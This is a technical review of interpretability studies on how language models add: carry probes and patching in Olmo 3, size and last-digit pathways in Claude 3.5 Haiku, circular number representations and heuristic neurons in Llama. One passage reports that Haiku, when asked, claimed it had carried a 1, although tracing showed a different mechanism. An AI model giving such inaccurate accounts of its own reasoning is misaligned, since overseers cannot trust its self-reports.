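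The timing doesn't show whether the model has computed a carry at all. In the base version of this model, the operands reach the final position in layers 15 and 16, in the middle of the range where Yan's probes improve. Once both units digits are available, even a linear probe can compute the carry from them, even if the model hasn't, provided the activity represents the size of each digit along a straight line. The carry out of the hundreds is easier still to detect, because it only indicates whether the sum is 1,000 or more, which a rough estimate would usually reveal.

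Yan's probes could also identify the exact sum within a range of ten, such as 500 to 509, with nearly perfect accuracy by layer 19. In column addition, the carry has to be computed before the digits that depend on it. Here the carry and the sum become readable at about the same depth, so the probe might be inferring the carry from the sum. One could check this by testing the probe on problems with the same answer but different carries, such as 341 + 231 and 347 + 225, which both equal 572.

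A failed attempt to change a value is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. For comparison, Levy and Geva (2024) found in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that Llama 3 8B represents each digit of a number separately, as a position on a circle. Their probes read all the digits correctly 91% of the time. To test whether the model uses this representation, they gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit should turn 375 into 325.

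After a digit was edited, the model gave exactly the intended number in only 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers were at least close. Replacing the number at random would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the representation clearly affects the answer. Edits usually failed to give the exact result even though the task requires no adding and probes can read the digits well, so a carry might be at least as hard to edit.

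Some internal values are easier to control. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) divides a model's activity into a part that determines the digit it is about to write and a part with no direct effect on that digit. Combining the first part from one number with the second part from another made the model write the tens digit of the first number, followed by the units digit of the second. The model therefore holds information at one step that determines what it writes at the next, but that information identifies the number to be written, not a carry.

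Wen and colleagues come closer to controlling a carry by steering Qwen3-4B along the direction they associate with the carry potential. They describe four sums in detail. Two correct answers, with potentials of 1.62 and 2.36, changed only after a shift of about 0.5 on their scale. Two wrong answers had potentials of 1.96 and 2.00, close to the boundary between a carry of 1 and a carry of 2. Shifts of about 0.1 and 0.3 corrected them.

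The model would produce this ordering if it rounds an estimate of the carry. But the choice was always between 4 and 5, and any direction that favours one of those digits over the other would also change the least certain answers first. Four examples are too few to distinguish between these explanations. A better test would use sums in which the same change of carry turns a 7 into an 8.

### Three ways of changing the carry in Olmo 3

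In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton tried both to read the carry and to change it. The study used three versions of Olmo 3 7B. The supervised checkpoint was trained on example answers, the preference checkpoint was also trained on comparisons of better and worse answers, and the final checkpoint was further trained with rewards for answers that a program can check. The probes gave similar results for the supervised and final checkpoints.

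| Carry and location | Guessing the more common value | Supervised | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the column, end of prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Into the column, two-thirds through written reasoning | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Into the column, answer digits | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |
| Out of the column, end of prompt | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Out of the column, answer digits | 54.8% | 74.9% | 72.2% |

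Dalton's probes do better than guessing at the end of the prompt and in the answer, but they are much less accurate than Yan's. Part of the difference is probably due to method. Dalton averages over all layers, including early ones, and had at most 192 training examples per checkpoint, while Yan had 1,000 sums for each column and used only one length of number. Even so, no layer exceeded about 78% accuracy. The results show that the activity contains some information about carries, but they don't show a clear carry value.

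Dalton first tried to change the carry by moving the model's activity along the direction the probe had learned, far enough to make a carry look like no carry or the reverse. On 73 sums, this had no more effect on the answer than equally large moves in random directions.

The second attempt used a version of distributed alignment search that learns both which directions to swap and how many to include. Dalton trained it on 1,024 pairs of four-digit sums and tested it on 64 new pairs. The two sums in each pair differed in the carry into the tens or hundreds column but had the same answer digit in the column to its right. For example, 2431 + 3241 = 5672 could be paired with 2437 + 3245 = 5682. Changing the carry into the tens column of the first sum should change its answer from 5672 to 5682. An intervention counted as successful only if the whole answer matched the prediction.

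The third attempt was direct activation patching. At layer 27 of 32, Dalton replaced the activations at the eight tokens just before the calculation of the chosen column with activations from a sum that had the opposite carry.

| Result on 64 pairs | Learned swap, supervised | Learned swap, final | Direct patching, either checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
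| All other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% | 92.2% |

In the supervised checkpoint, the learned swap gave the predicted answer for one pair out of 64 and disturbed other digits in over a third of cases. In the final checkpoint, it gave the predicted answer for eight pairs. The learned directions made up about half of the activity at that position, so the low success rate was not due to the intervention being too small. Patching usually left the rest of the answer intact but never produced the complete answer that the opposite carry would give.

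These failures are limited evidence about how a model adds without written steps, because the carry was already in the text. For the learned swap, the prompt included finished columns, each with its total, the digit to write and the digit to carry. The best intervention changed the activity at layer 7, just before the next column, so attention heads in the 24 later layers could read the carry from the text again. Patching at layer 27 may be too late, because the model may already have used the carry by then. Dalton also lists as possible explanations that the carry's representation is spread over many positions, that it is nonlinear, or that the model has no separate carry value. The experiments cannot show which explanation is correct.

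In 15 pairs taken from the models' own written reasoning, patching at layer 27 raised the odds of the predicted digit by about a third on average within each checkpoint, but had little effect on the complete answer. Dalton treats this result as exploratory because the same method had failed on the larger controlled set. Patching did work in the small transformers that Satariyan and colleagues trained to multiply, so the technique can succeed when a model stores information about the carry in one known place.

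### Had the model seen the sums before?

If Olmo 3 has memorized the answers, it may not compute a carry at all. Dalton therefore looked for the 98 test equations of each length in about 2.6 million records from the public data used in the later stages of training.

| Digits in each operand | Equations found | Accuracy, range over the three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 of 98 | 97.7–99.6% |
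| 6 | 0 of 98 | 60.4–72.8% |

Of the four-digit equations, only 9999 + 1 appeared. High accuracy on two-digit sums is poor evidence of computation, since the model had seen most of the equations in the later stages of training alone. Recall of complete equations from these stages cannot explain any of the correct answers to six-digit sums. The search did not cover the much larger collection of text used in the first stage. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, so a random pair is unlikely to appear there either, but patterned sums such as 999,999 + 1 may well appear.

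A second test of recall uses equivalent equations. Dalton wrote 1,084 variants of the original sums, each with the same answer as its original and carries in the same columns. For example, 47 + 38 and 46 + 39 both equal 85 and both carry from the units. A model that remembers an equation but cannot add should do worse on that equation's variants. Similar accuracy on both would be evidence against recall. This evidence would be strongest for long numbers, because a model may have seen a two-digit sum and all its variants. Neither test can detect partial recall, in which a model remembers, for example, the sum of the last three digits and combines it with other steps.

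### Carries written as text

When a model writes out the steps of an addition, each line depends on only two digits and one carry. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible combinations, few enough to memorise. The text stores the carry, attention can copy it to the next step, and the procedure works for numbers of any length as long as the model keeps track of which digits it is adding. The written steps can therefore follow an addition algorithm even if each forward pass, the single run through the network that produces a token, only looks up a small result. When the model has to answer at once, it has no written carry, and whatever it uses instead does not have to resemble column addition.

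Written steps clearly helped only one checkpoint. Dalton compared accuracy on the same sums with and without written steps, excluding sums where either answer was unfinished.

| Checkpoint | Sums compared | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| Preference | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Final | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% |

The improvement was statistically significant only for the final checkpoint, and Dalton could not show that this improvement was larger than the supervised checkpoint's. The final checkpoint did not finish many longer answers, so its comparison includes only 63 of the 128 six-digit sums. The quality of the written steps seems to matter more than which checkpoint uses them. When Dalton gave each checkpoint reasoning written by the others, all three did best with the final checkpoint's reasoning.

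A model can also write out steps for a sum it could have answered without them. On 100 sums of two- and four-digit numbers, the supervised and final checkpoints answered 99% and 98% correctly with no reasoning. When they had to continue from the supervised checkpoint's complete reasoning, accuracy fell to 89% and 91%. When Dalton stopped the reasoning two-thirds of the way through and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to about 20%, apparently because the unfinished text led the models towards partial results.

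The supervised checkpoint had written faulty reasoning for ten sums that both checkpoints could solve directly. When given the faulty steps, the supervised checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final checkpoint did so seven times. This is the clearest evidence that the written steps influence the answer rather than just describe one the model has already produced internally.

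To find out which steps matter, Dalton prevented later tokens from attending to selected statements. Blocking a statement that uses a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", was not much more disruptive than blocking a random one. The statement before it usually gives the carry too, so Dalton next blocked both. This reduced the final checkpoint's accuracy on four-digit sums from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking two random statements reduced it to 78.6%. The supervised checkpoint also started at 92.9%, and fell to 57.1% with both carry statements blocked and 89.3% with two random ones blocked.

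This suggests that the models read carries from their own text. But blocking the two statements also caused errors in other columns and left more answers unfinished, so losing the carry cannot explain the whole drop. A more precise test would change a written carry from 1 to 0, leave everything else visible, and check whether only the next digit changes.

Each step depended mostly on nearby steps, as column addition requires. In the final checkpoint, blocking a step affected predictions for the next step about 65 times as much as predictions for steps at least eleven places later. The same pattern would arise in almost any text in which each sentence builds on the previous one, so it is consistent with an addition algorithm but not specific to one.

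In one such step, the written reasoning contained "6+8+1=15", where the 1 is the carry. Dalton used a method that translates a layer's activity into likely words and applied it at layer 23, just before the result. In every checkpoint, 14 received a higher probability than 15, although the next token in the text was 15. The model may have added the two digits first and included the carry in a later layer, like the correction that the attention-head experiments suggest. But this is a single example, and the translation method is approximate.

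## Rough size and exact last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to get the tens digit of 36 + 59 right without working out a carry. Some of its components estimate the size of the sum, others determine the last digit exactly, and only one number fits both the estimate and the last digit.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

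The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that breaks their activity into features, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "this number ends in 6". They traced how the features influenced one another while the model answered "calc: 36+59=". To see what a feature responds to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

On the size pathway, a feature for adding a number near 57 activates one for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which activates one for sums near 92. On the digit pathway, features for the endings 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Another pathway estimates the size somewhat more precisely. The pathways combine to produce 95 only near the end of the network.

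In the school method for 36 + 59, the tens digits give 3 + 5 = 8, and the carry determines whether the answer is 85 or 95. Here, the digit pathway narrows the answer to numbers ending in 5, and the size pathway selects the one nearest its estimate. If the estimate is 92, the answer is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. The carry affects the answer through the size of the sum, but no component has to represent it as a 0 or a 1.

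The estimate can be quite rough. Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain each final digit exactly once, so within a range of ten, the last digit always picks out one answer. In a range of 11 to 19 numbers, the last digit may fit one number or two, depending on where the range lies. In a range of 20, every final digit occurs twice, so the answer is always ambiguous. The next table shows how precisely the size pathway must represent the operands.

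| What the size pathway knows | Possible sums | Those ending in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The tens digits, 3 and 5 | 80 to 98 | 85, 95 |
| Each operand to the nearest ten, 40 and 60 | 90 to 108 | 95, 105 |
| Each operand within a range of five, 34–38 and 57–61 | 91 to 99 | 95 |

The operands' tens digits determine the sum's tens digit except for any carry from the units. The size pathway therefore also needs some information about the units, though much less than their exact values.

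The feature for the endings 6 and 9 looks like an entry in a memorised addition table, and a model has a mathematical reason to have such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if their total exceeds a threshold. A single feature that detected every sum equal to 5 directly from the operands would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But together, those two sums have the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the input totals for the first pair both exceed the threshold, at least one in the second pair must too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the features for particular pairs of endings provide.

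### What happened when the researchers suppressed features

To check that the model uses these pathways, the researchers reversed the activity of one group of features at a time. Reversing the feature for a number ending in 6 suppressed the rest of the digit pathway but left most of the size pathway intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Reversing the rough-size features of the operands suppressed the size pathway but not the digit pathway. When they reversed the feature for the pair of endings, the model's probabilities spread over a range of about five numbers.

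The tens digit of 98 is still right, which supports the idea of separate pathways. The new units digit is harder to explain. Replacing the missing 6 with a second 9 would give an 8, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But the same kind of substitution doesn't explain the 91 produced by removing the 9 instead, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

These interventions do not rule out a hidden carry, because a model that adds by columns could also produce 98, as the sum of 39 and 59. Swapping in the feature for the endings 2 and 3, which also give a last digit of 5 but do not carry, would distinguish the two explanations. A model that combines size and last digit should still answer 95, while one that carries should answer 85. The researchers do not report this swap.

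The tracing is also incomplete. The substitute reproduces the output of Haiku's MLPs with an error of about 22%. The researchers also kept the attention weights fixed during the interventions, so they would have missed any effect that works by redirecting attention.

### One digit fact in many texts

The feature for the endings 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement began at minute 6. The earlier rows suggested that the measurement would last about 39 minutes and so end at minute 45. In a business table, the feature was active where costs rose by about $9,000 from $26,880.

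In one case, Haiku predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume dates from 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Haiku predicted that year using several of the features it uses for 36 + 59, together with features for the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced the feature for the endings 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18.

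The model can also use such a fact as an intermediate result. In a line of code containing (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 favour 9 as the next token by default. But other features, which activate on unfinished calculations, cause the model to use the 9 in the multiplication instead, and it answers 27.

By the definitions used so far, the digit fact is both lookup and part of a computation. The model has stored that final digits 6 and 9, in either order, give 5. This one fact applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums with operands from 0 to 99, including sums that never occurred in training. For 36 + 59, the model looked up the last digit and then combined it with an estimate of the sum, a step that works the same way for many inputs.

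This procedure is an addition algorithm if the estimate always falls within five of the true sum. It is then correct for every pair of operands in the range, and its intermediate values are a size and a final digit instead of a carry. If the estimate sometimes misses by more than five, the procedure is a good approximation that occasionally gives an answer off by ten.

Haiku described a different method when asked how it had arrived at 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before. Haiku presumably learned to describe addition from texts that explain the school method, and learned to add by predicting the results. Its explanation came after the answer and so could not have influenced it, unlike the steps that Olmo 3 wrote before answering. A model's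 report that it carried a 1 is therefore not evidence that it did so internally.

### Waves for size and waves for remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* by studying how models represent numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on sums of numbers up to 260. It then solved 99.74% of the sums they had kept out of training.

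A Fourier feature represents a number by its position on a repeating wave or, equivalently, on a circle. A feature with period 10 makes one full turn every ten numbers, so 5, 15 and 95 share the same position and the feature indicates only the last digit. A feature with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. These high-frequency features give the remainder after division by the period. A low-frequency feature, with a period of several hundred, changes slowly from one number to the next, so it gives the approximate size.

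Zhou and colleagues looked at how each layer changed the scores of the possible answers to "Put together 15 and 93". Some components raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of every number with the right remainder, such as all even numbers. Adding the five strongest waves in the final scores was enough to pick out 108. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's best answer was often within 10 of the correct one, and it became exact only later. This gradual progress is evidence against a stored table of whole sums, which could supply the answer in one step.

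The researchers also found that performance did not suffer when they filtered low frequencies out of the attention layers or high frequencies out of the MLPs. In this model, the attention layers therefore contribute mainly remainders, and the MLPs contribute mainly size.

GPT-2 XL apparently learned this method from its earlier training on ordinary text. When the same network was trained on sums from scratch, it used only the low frequencies and was less accurate, but it reached perfect accuracy once the researchers gave it number embeddings from a pre-trained model. The way numbers are split into tokens also matters. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models trained from scratch developed circular representations when each number took up several tokens, because every output token is then a remainder after division by 1,000. When each number was a single token, the optimiser, the procedure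 that adjusts the model's parameters, determined whether these representations developed.

### Adding by turning circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe the representation as a helix, which combines a line for the size of a number with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They propose that the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, as one would add hours on a clock face. The table gives 36 + 59 as a worked example.

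| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5, same as 0 | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 15, same as 5 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | About 95 |

On the circle of period 10, 6 + 9 goes past a full turn and lands on 5. In the school method, that turn would become the carry. The period-10 circle doesn't record it, so the tens digit has to come from the larger circle.

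Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, they replaced the activity at the first operand with the values their helix predicted for a different number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the complete original activity for that number. A polynomial curve with the same number of parameters raised it by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no effect. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses about the operand, and the formula's flexibility alone does not explain this.

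They also followed the calculation through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the operands' helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that into scores for the possible answers. Adding angles requires multiplying sines and cosines, as in cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but the researchers could not isolate this step, so how the MLPs combine the two helices is still unknown. The helix for the sum explained less of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's, and the researchers think Llama may use additional methods.

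A model that represents numbers along a line may still need circles, because the line can be too imprecise for exact sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. The line explained 99.7% of the variation, but adding numbers along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. A rough calculation gives the same result. A fit that good corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 per number, or 2.2 for the sum of two. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate falls within half a unit of the true sum only about 18% of the time. But it falls within five units about 97% of the time, which is close enough if the circles supply the last digit.

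### Errors of exactly ten

This method should produce a particular kind of error. Suppose each circle scores a candidate answer 1 if it sits exactly where the sum should be and −1 if it sits on the opposite side. Weighting all four circles equally gives these scores for 36 + 59:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
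| 94 or 96 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The close competitors are the numbers ten away from the answer, 95. Only the largest circle separates them from 95, and the margin is small.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this prediction. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. An answer that is 10 too low looks like a forgotten carry, and GPT-3's developers had taken such errors as a sign that their model was attempting the school method. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J was forgetting carries. If it were, the answers that were 10 too low should have occurred mainly where the units add up to 10 or more, but they were not significantly more common there. Forgetting a carry also cannot produce an answer that is 10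 too high. They attribute the excess of low answers to a general bias toward smaller numbers in the model's final scores.

Errors of ten are therefore poor evidence that a model carries, at least if it writes the whole answer as one token. The evidence is better for the models that Wang and colleagues studied, which write one digit at a time. In those models, disabling a few attention heads caused the missing 1s.

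### One addition module for sums and dates

A model with a general method for adding might also use it for questions that do not look like sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model seems to convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February, rather than recall a memorised answer or move around a circle of twelve months, even though it represents the months in a circle.

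They first looked for the place where the model combines the two inputs. They used distributed alignment search, which Mueller and colleagues had used to look for a carry, and applied it separately to months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. In the three calendar and clock tasks, they could swap either input with over 95% success at the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, success fell sharply, by about 80 percentage points for the month, and they could swap the result of the addition instead.

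Then they moved results between tasks. When they inserted the layer-18 activity for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention, and for all three tasks it worked at least 40% of the time. When they instead inserted the activity for "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The activity also differed between 9 and 21, although both correspond to September, and a table of memorised months would not require that difference.

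The model often added correctly even when its final answer was wrong. When it got a question about months wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, inserting the activity into a sum revealed the right total in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model made its mistake when converting the total (10 + 20 = 30 in this example) into a month.

Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. All the neurons that matter for months and weekdays, and all but one of those that matter for hours, are among the 28. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Disabling the two with period 2 shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as one would expect if those two distinguish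 odd from even.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* illustrates the method with 6 + 8. The sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and 4 when divided by 5 or 10. The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 cannot distinguish 4, 14 and 24. The circle of period 20 can separate 4 from 14, because numbers ten apart lie on opposite sides of it. It would also separate 85 from 95, so it supplies the same information as a carry. The helix account of GPT-J includes no such circle, which may be one reason why Llama adds more reliably.

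The same arithmetic explains why the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. The two numbers differ by 100, which is a multiple of all six periods, so they have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds in questions about dates because those questions never require them.

The neurons again have features of both lookup and computation. In the questions about hours, one neuron combines a signal that the starting hour is a multiple of 5 with a signal that the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. This resembles an entry in a small lookup table, but the model uses it as one of several contributions that together determine the correct position on the circle.

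This account may also explain why Mueller and colleagues failed to find a carry in the same model. If the model gets its answer from circles, it has no separate carry.

The evidence has gaps. To change the month by adjusting the circles directly, the researchers had to make them ten times larger than normal. Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete. The model still gets about a quarter of the sums right without the 28 neurons, so other components must contribute. The researchers also tested only one model, with operands up to 100, and did not compare frequent operands with rare ones or sums with and without a carry. Still, the findings show that very different questions can share one mechanism, which makes a separate mechanism for each kind of sum less plausible.

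### A carry that the model rounds

Models that write one digit at a time cannot settle the tens and units together, but they could still use an estimate of size. In the account that Wen and colleagues propose, the model rounds down a noisy estimate of the carry potential. If the columns to the right total *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, starting with the nearest, the carry potential is

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

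In their own example, 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits total 14 and the units digits total 11. The potential for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1, and even a poor estimate would give the right carry. By contrast, in 158 + 274 + 367 = 799, the tens digits total 18 and the units digits total 19. The potential is 1.8 + 0.19 = 1.99, so the carry is again 1, but raising the last number by 1 makes the potential 2.00, the carry 2 and the answer 800.

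With σ as the standard deviation of the noise and *d* as the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(*d*/σ) + Q((1 − *d*)/σ)

where Q(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than *x* standard deviations above its average. The table applies the formula to Qwen3-4B's noise levels with three operands (0.05) and five (0.25).

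| Carry potential | Predicted errors at σ = 0.05 | Predicted errors at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | Almost none | 5% |
| 1.80 | Almost none | 21% |
| 1.90 | 2% | 34% |
| 1.99 | 42% | 48% |

The observed errors follow this pattern fairly well. The formula explained 80% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's error rate on sums of three ten-digit operands. It explained about 70% in Qwen3-8B, with twelve-digit operands and noise of about 0.05, and in Gemma 3 4B, with noise of about 0.07. At least for Qwen3-4B, the comparison includes only digits that were off by one, but these made up 93% of the errors at the position Wen and colleagues examined most closely.

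A good fit does not show that the model contains such an estimate, because a model that looks only one column ahead would also make most of its errors near whole numbers, though spread more widely around them. A wrong carry should also turn a 9 into a 0 as easily as a 4 into a 5, but Wen and colleagues found that the last layer places 9 and 0 far apart, and they expect this to prevent the model from confusing them. If it rarely does confuse them, some of the noise must affect the choice of digit rather than the carry.

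The researchers also used the idea to correct answers. One probe read the column's total from the last layer and another read the carry potential. If no plausible carry could explain the digit that Qwen3-4B produced, a program replaced it. This fixed 30% of the wrong digits while leaving 98% of the right ones unchanged, and raised the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. The model therefore still contains some information about the right answer when it gets the answer wrong. But the researchers trained both probes on correct values, so the probes may be doing part of the calculation.

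In Qwen3-4B, probes for both the column's total and the carry potential became accurate at layer 24 of 36. The model thus seems to compute the two together rather than one after the other.

Rounding a noisy estimate may also be an early stage in learning, before a network forms distinct categories for digits. Wen and colleagues studied the small addition models of Quirke and colleagues and found the same clustering of errors near whole numbers in one that had not finished training. In the fully trained version, the activity for different digits formed separate clusters with no continuous path between them.

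### How one threshold can look like two mechanisms

A single mechanism with a threshold can produce results that look like a carry switch. At noise of 0.05, the predicted error rate is almost zero for a potential of 1.80 and 42% for 1.99. The model would treat sums with an obvious carry and sums with a long carry chain in the same way, yet its accuracy would be near-perfect on the first group and no better than guessing on the second. Someone comparing the groups could easily conclude that it has a method only for the first.

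Ablation could mislead in the same way. If disabling a component raised the noise from 0.05 to 0.25, then according to the table, errors would rise by 5 percentage points at a potential of 1.50, by 32 at 1.90 and by only 6 at 1.99, where the model was already close to guessing. The component would seem to belong to a special circuit for moderately difficult carries, even though it only makes a general estimate more precise.

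To tell the difference, researchers would have to arrange sums by their distance from the threshold instead of splitting them into two groups. If the model makes a single noisy estimate, the damage should change gradually with distance. If it switches between two methods, the damage should jump at the point where it switches and be about equal for sums handled by the same method.

The effect of operand frequency could also come from an error threshold. A model that combines an exact last digit with an estimated size gets the sum wrong when the estimate is off by more than five. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 2 for frequent operands and 4 for rare ones, the error rates are about 1% and 21%. This 20-percentage-point gap is slightly larger than the 15 to 17 points that Razeghi and colleagues first measured for GPT-J's additions with solved examples in the prompt, and it requires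 no memorised sums. The wrong answers should then be off by exactly ten, as most of GPT-J's are, and such errors should be more common for rare operands than for frequent ones of the same size. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not sort GPT-J's errors by operand frequency, so the second prediction remains untested.

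## Heuristic neurons in Llama 3 and the weights that arithmetic depends on

The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B are orderly, with each group tied to its own period. Nikankin and colleagues describe a much less orderly system in Llama 3 8B. They argue that the model relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than on an algorithm or memorised sums. Each rule responds to a pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit.

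### The circuit for arithmetic

The researchers gave the model problems in all four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300. To find the circuit, they applied activation patching to 100 problems per operation, taking the replacement activations from unrelated problems such as 21 + 17.

Arithmetic depended on few attention heads. The three that bring the operands and the operator to the final position were used for every operation. Addition, subtraction and division each needed only three more, while multiplication needed 20 heads in total. Together with the MLPs, these heads formed a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96.

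In the MLPs of the second half of the network, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5% of each layer, and 3,200 neurons in all) were enough for high faithfulness. Each operation had its own set of 3,200, and on average two of these sets shared 54% of their combined neurons.

### From 226 − 68 to 158

The table lists some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe and compares their rules with this problem.

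| Layer | What the neuron responds to | Does 226 − 68 = 158 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| First | A number above 100 | Yes, 226 does |
| First | A number ending in 8 | Yes, 68 does |
| 16 | A second operand ending in 8 | Yes |
| 24 | A result from 150 to 180 | Yes |
| 29 | A result that is a multiple of 8 | No, 158 leaves a remainder of 6 |
| 30 | Two equal operands | No |

The first-layer neurons work on each number separately and add information such as "ends in 8" to its token. The neuron in layer 16 most strongly raises the scores of numbers such as 369, 271 and 761, which are not plausible answers, so it probably supplies information for later neurons. Nikankin and colleagues call this an indirect heuristic. The neuron in layer 24 is a direct heuristic, because it raises the scores of the numbers from 150 to 180.

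Together, such small pushes can produce one answer. Suppose, for example, that four rules each add one point to every number that fits them.

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

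Many numbers fit each rule, but only 158 fits all four. Without the remainder rule, 158 would still score highest, by three points to two. Without the rule about the final digit, it would tie with 152 and 155. Losing a rule therefore spoils only some answers. The school method would require borrowing in two columns here, but none of the four rules involves borrowing.

### Sorting neurons into types

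Most of the rules are of three types. A range rule covers an interval, such as 150 to 180. A remainder rule covers numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number, such as multiples of 8. A digit-pattern rule covers numbers with certain digits in certain places. Each type can apply to an operand or to the result. Other rules cover equal operands and, in division, small sets of unrelated results.

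To decide whether a neuron follows a rule, the researchers counted the problems that fit the rule, then selected the same number of problems, choosing those on which the neuron was most active. For direct heuristics, they instead chose those on which the neuron most raised the score of the correct answer. They labeled the neuron with the rule if at least 60% of the selected problems fit it. By this standard, 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

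The standard is lenient for broad rules and much stricter for narrow ones. Half of all problems have an even first operand, so a neuron whose activity is unrelated to evenness would already reach a match of about 50% with that rule. Only 9% of the subtractions have a result from 150 to 180, so a 60% match with that rule is unlikely to be chance.

One neuron can also have several labels. A neuron in layer 31 that favours the numbers 250 to 259 was labelled for results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300 and results with a tens digit of 5. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the same method to the neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for addition whether the problem appears in symbols, Python code or words. They could label 594 of these neurons. For problems in symbols, the labels included 808 for digit patterns in the result, 596 for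 its remainder and 387 for its range. The labels therefore describe what the neurons do, but each label does not correspond to a separate part of the model.

### Disabling the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues tested the labels in two ways. They first disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the rule, and generally fell less on problems that did not. The model still solved many of the problems that fit, as one would expect if each answer depends on several rules.

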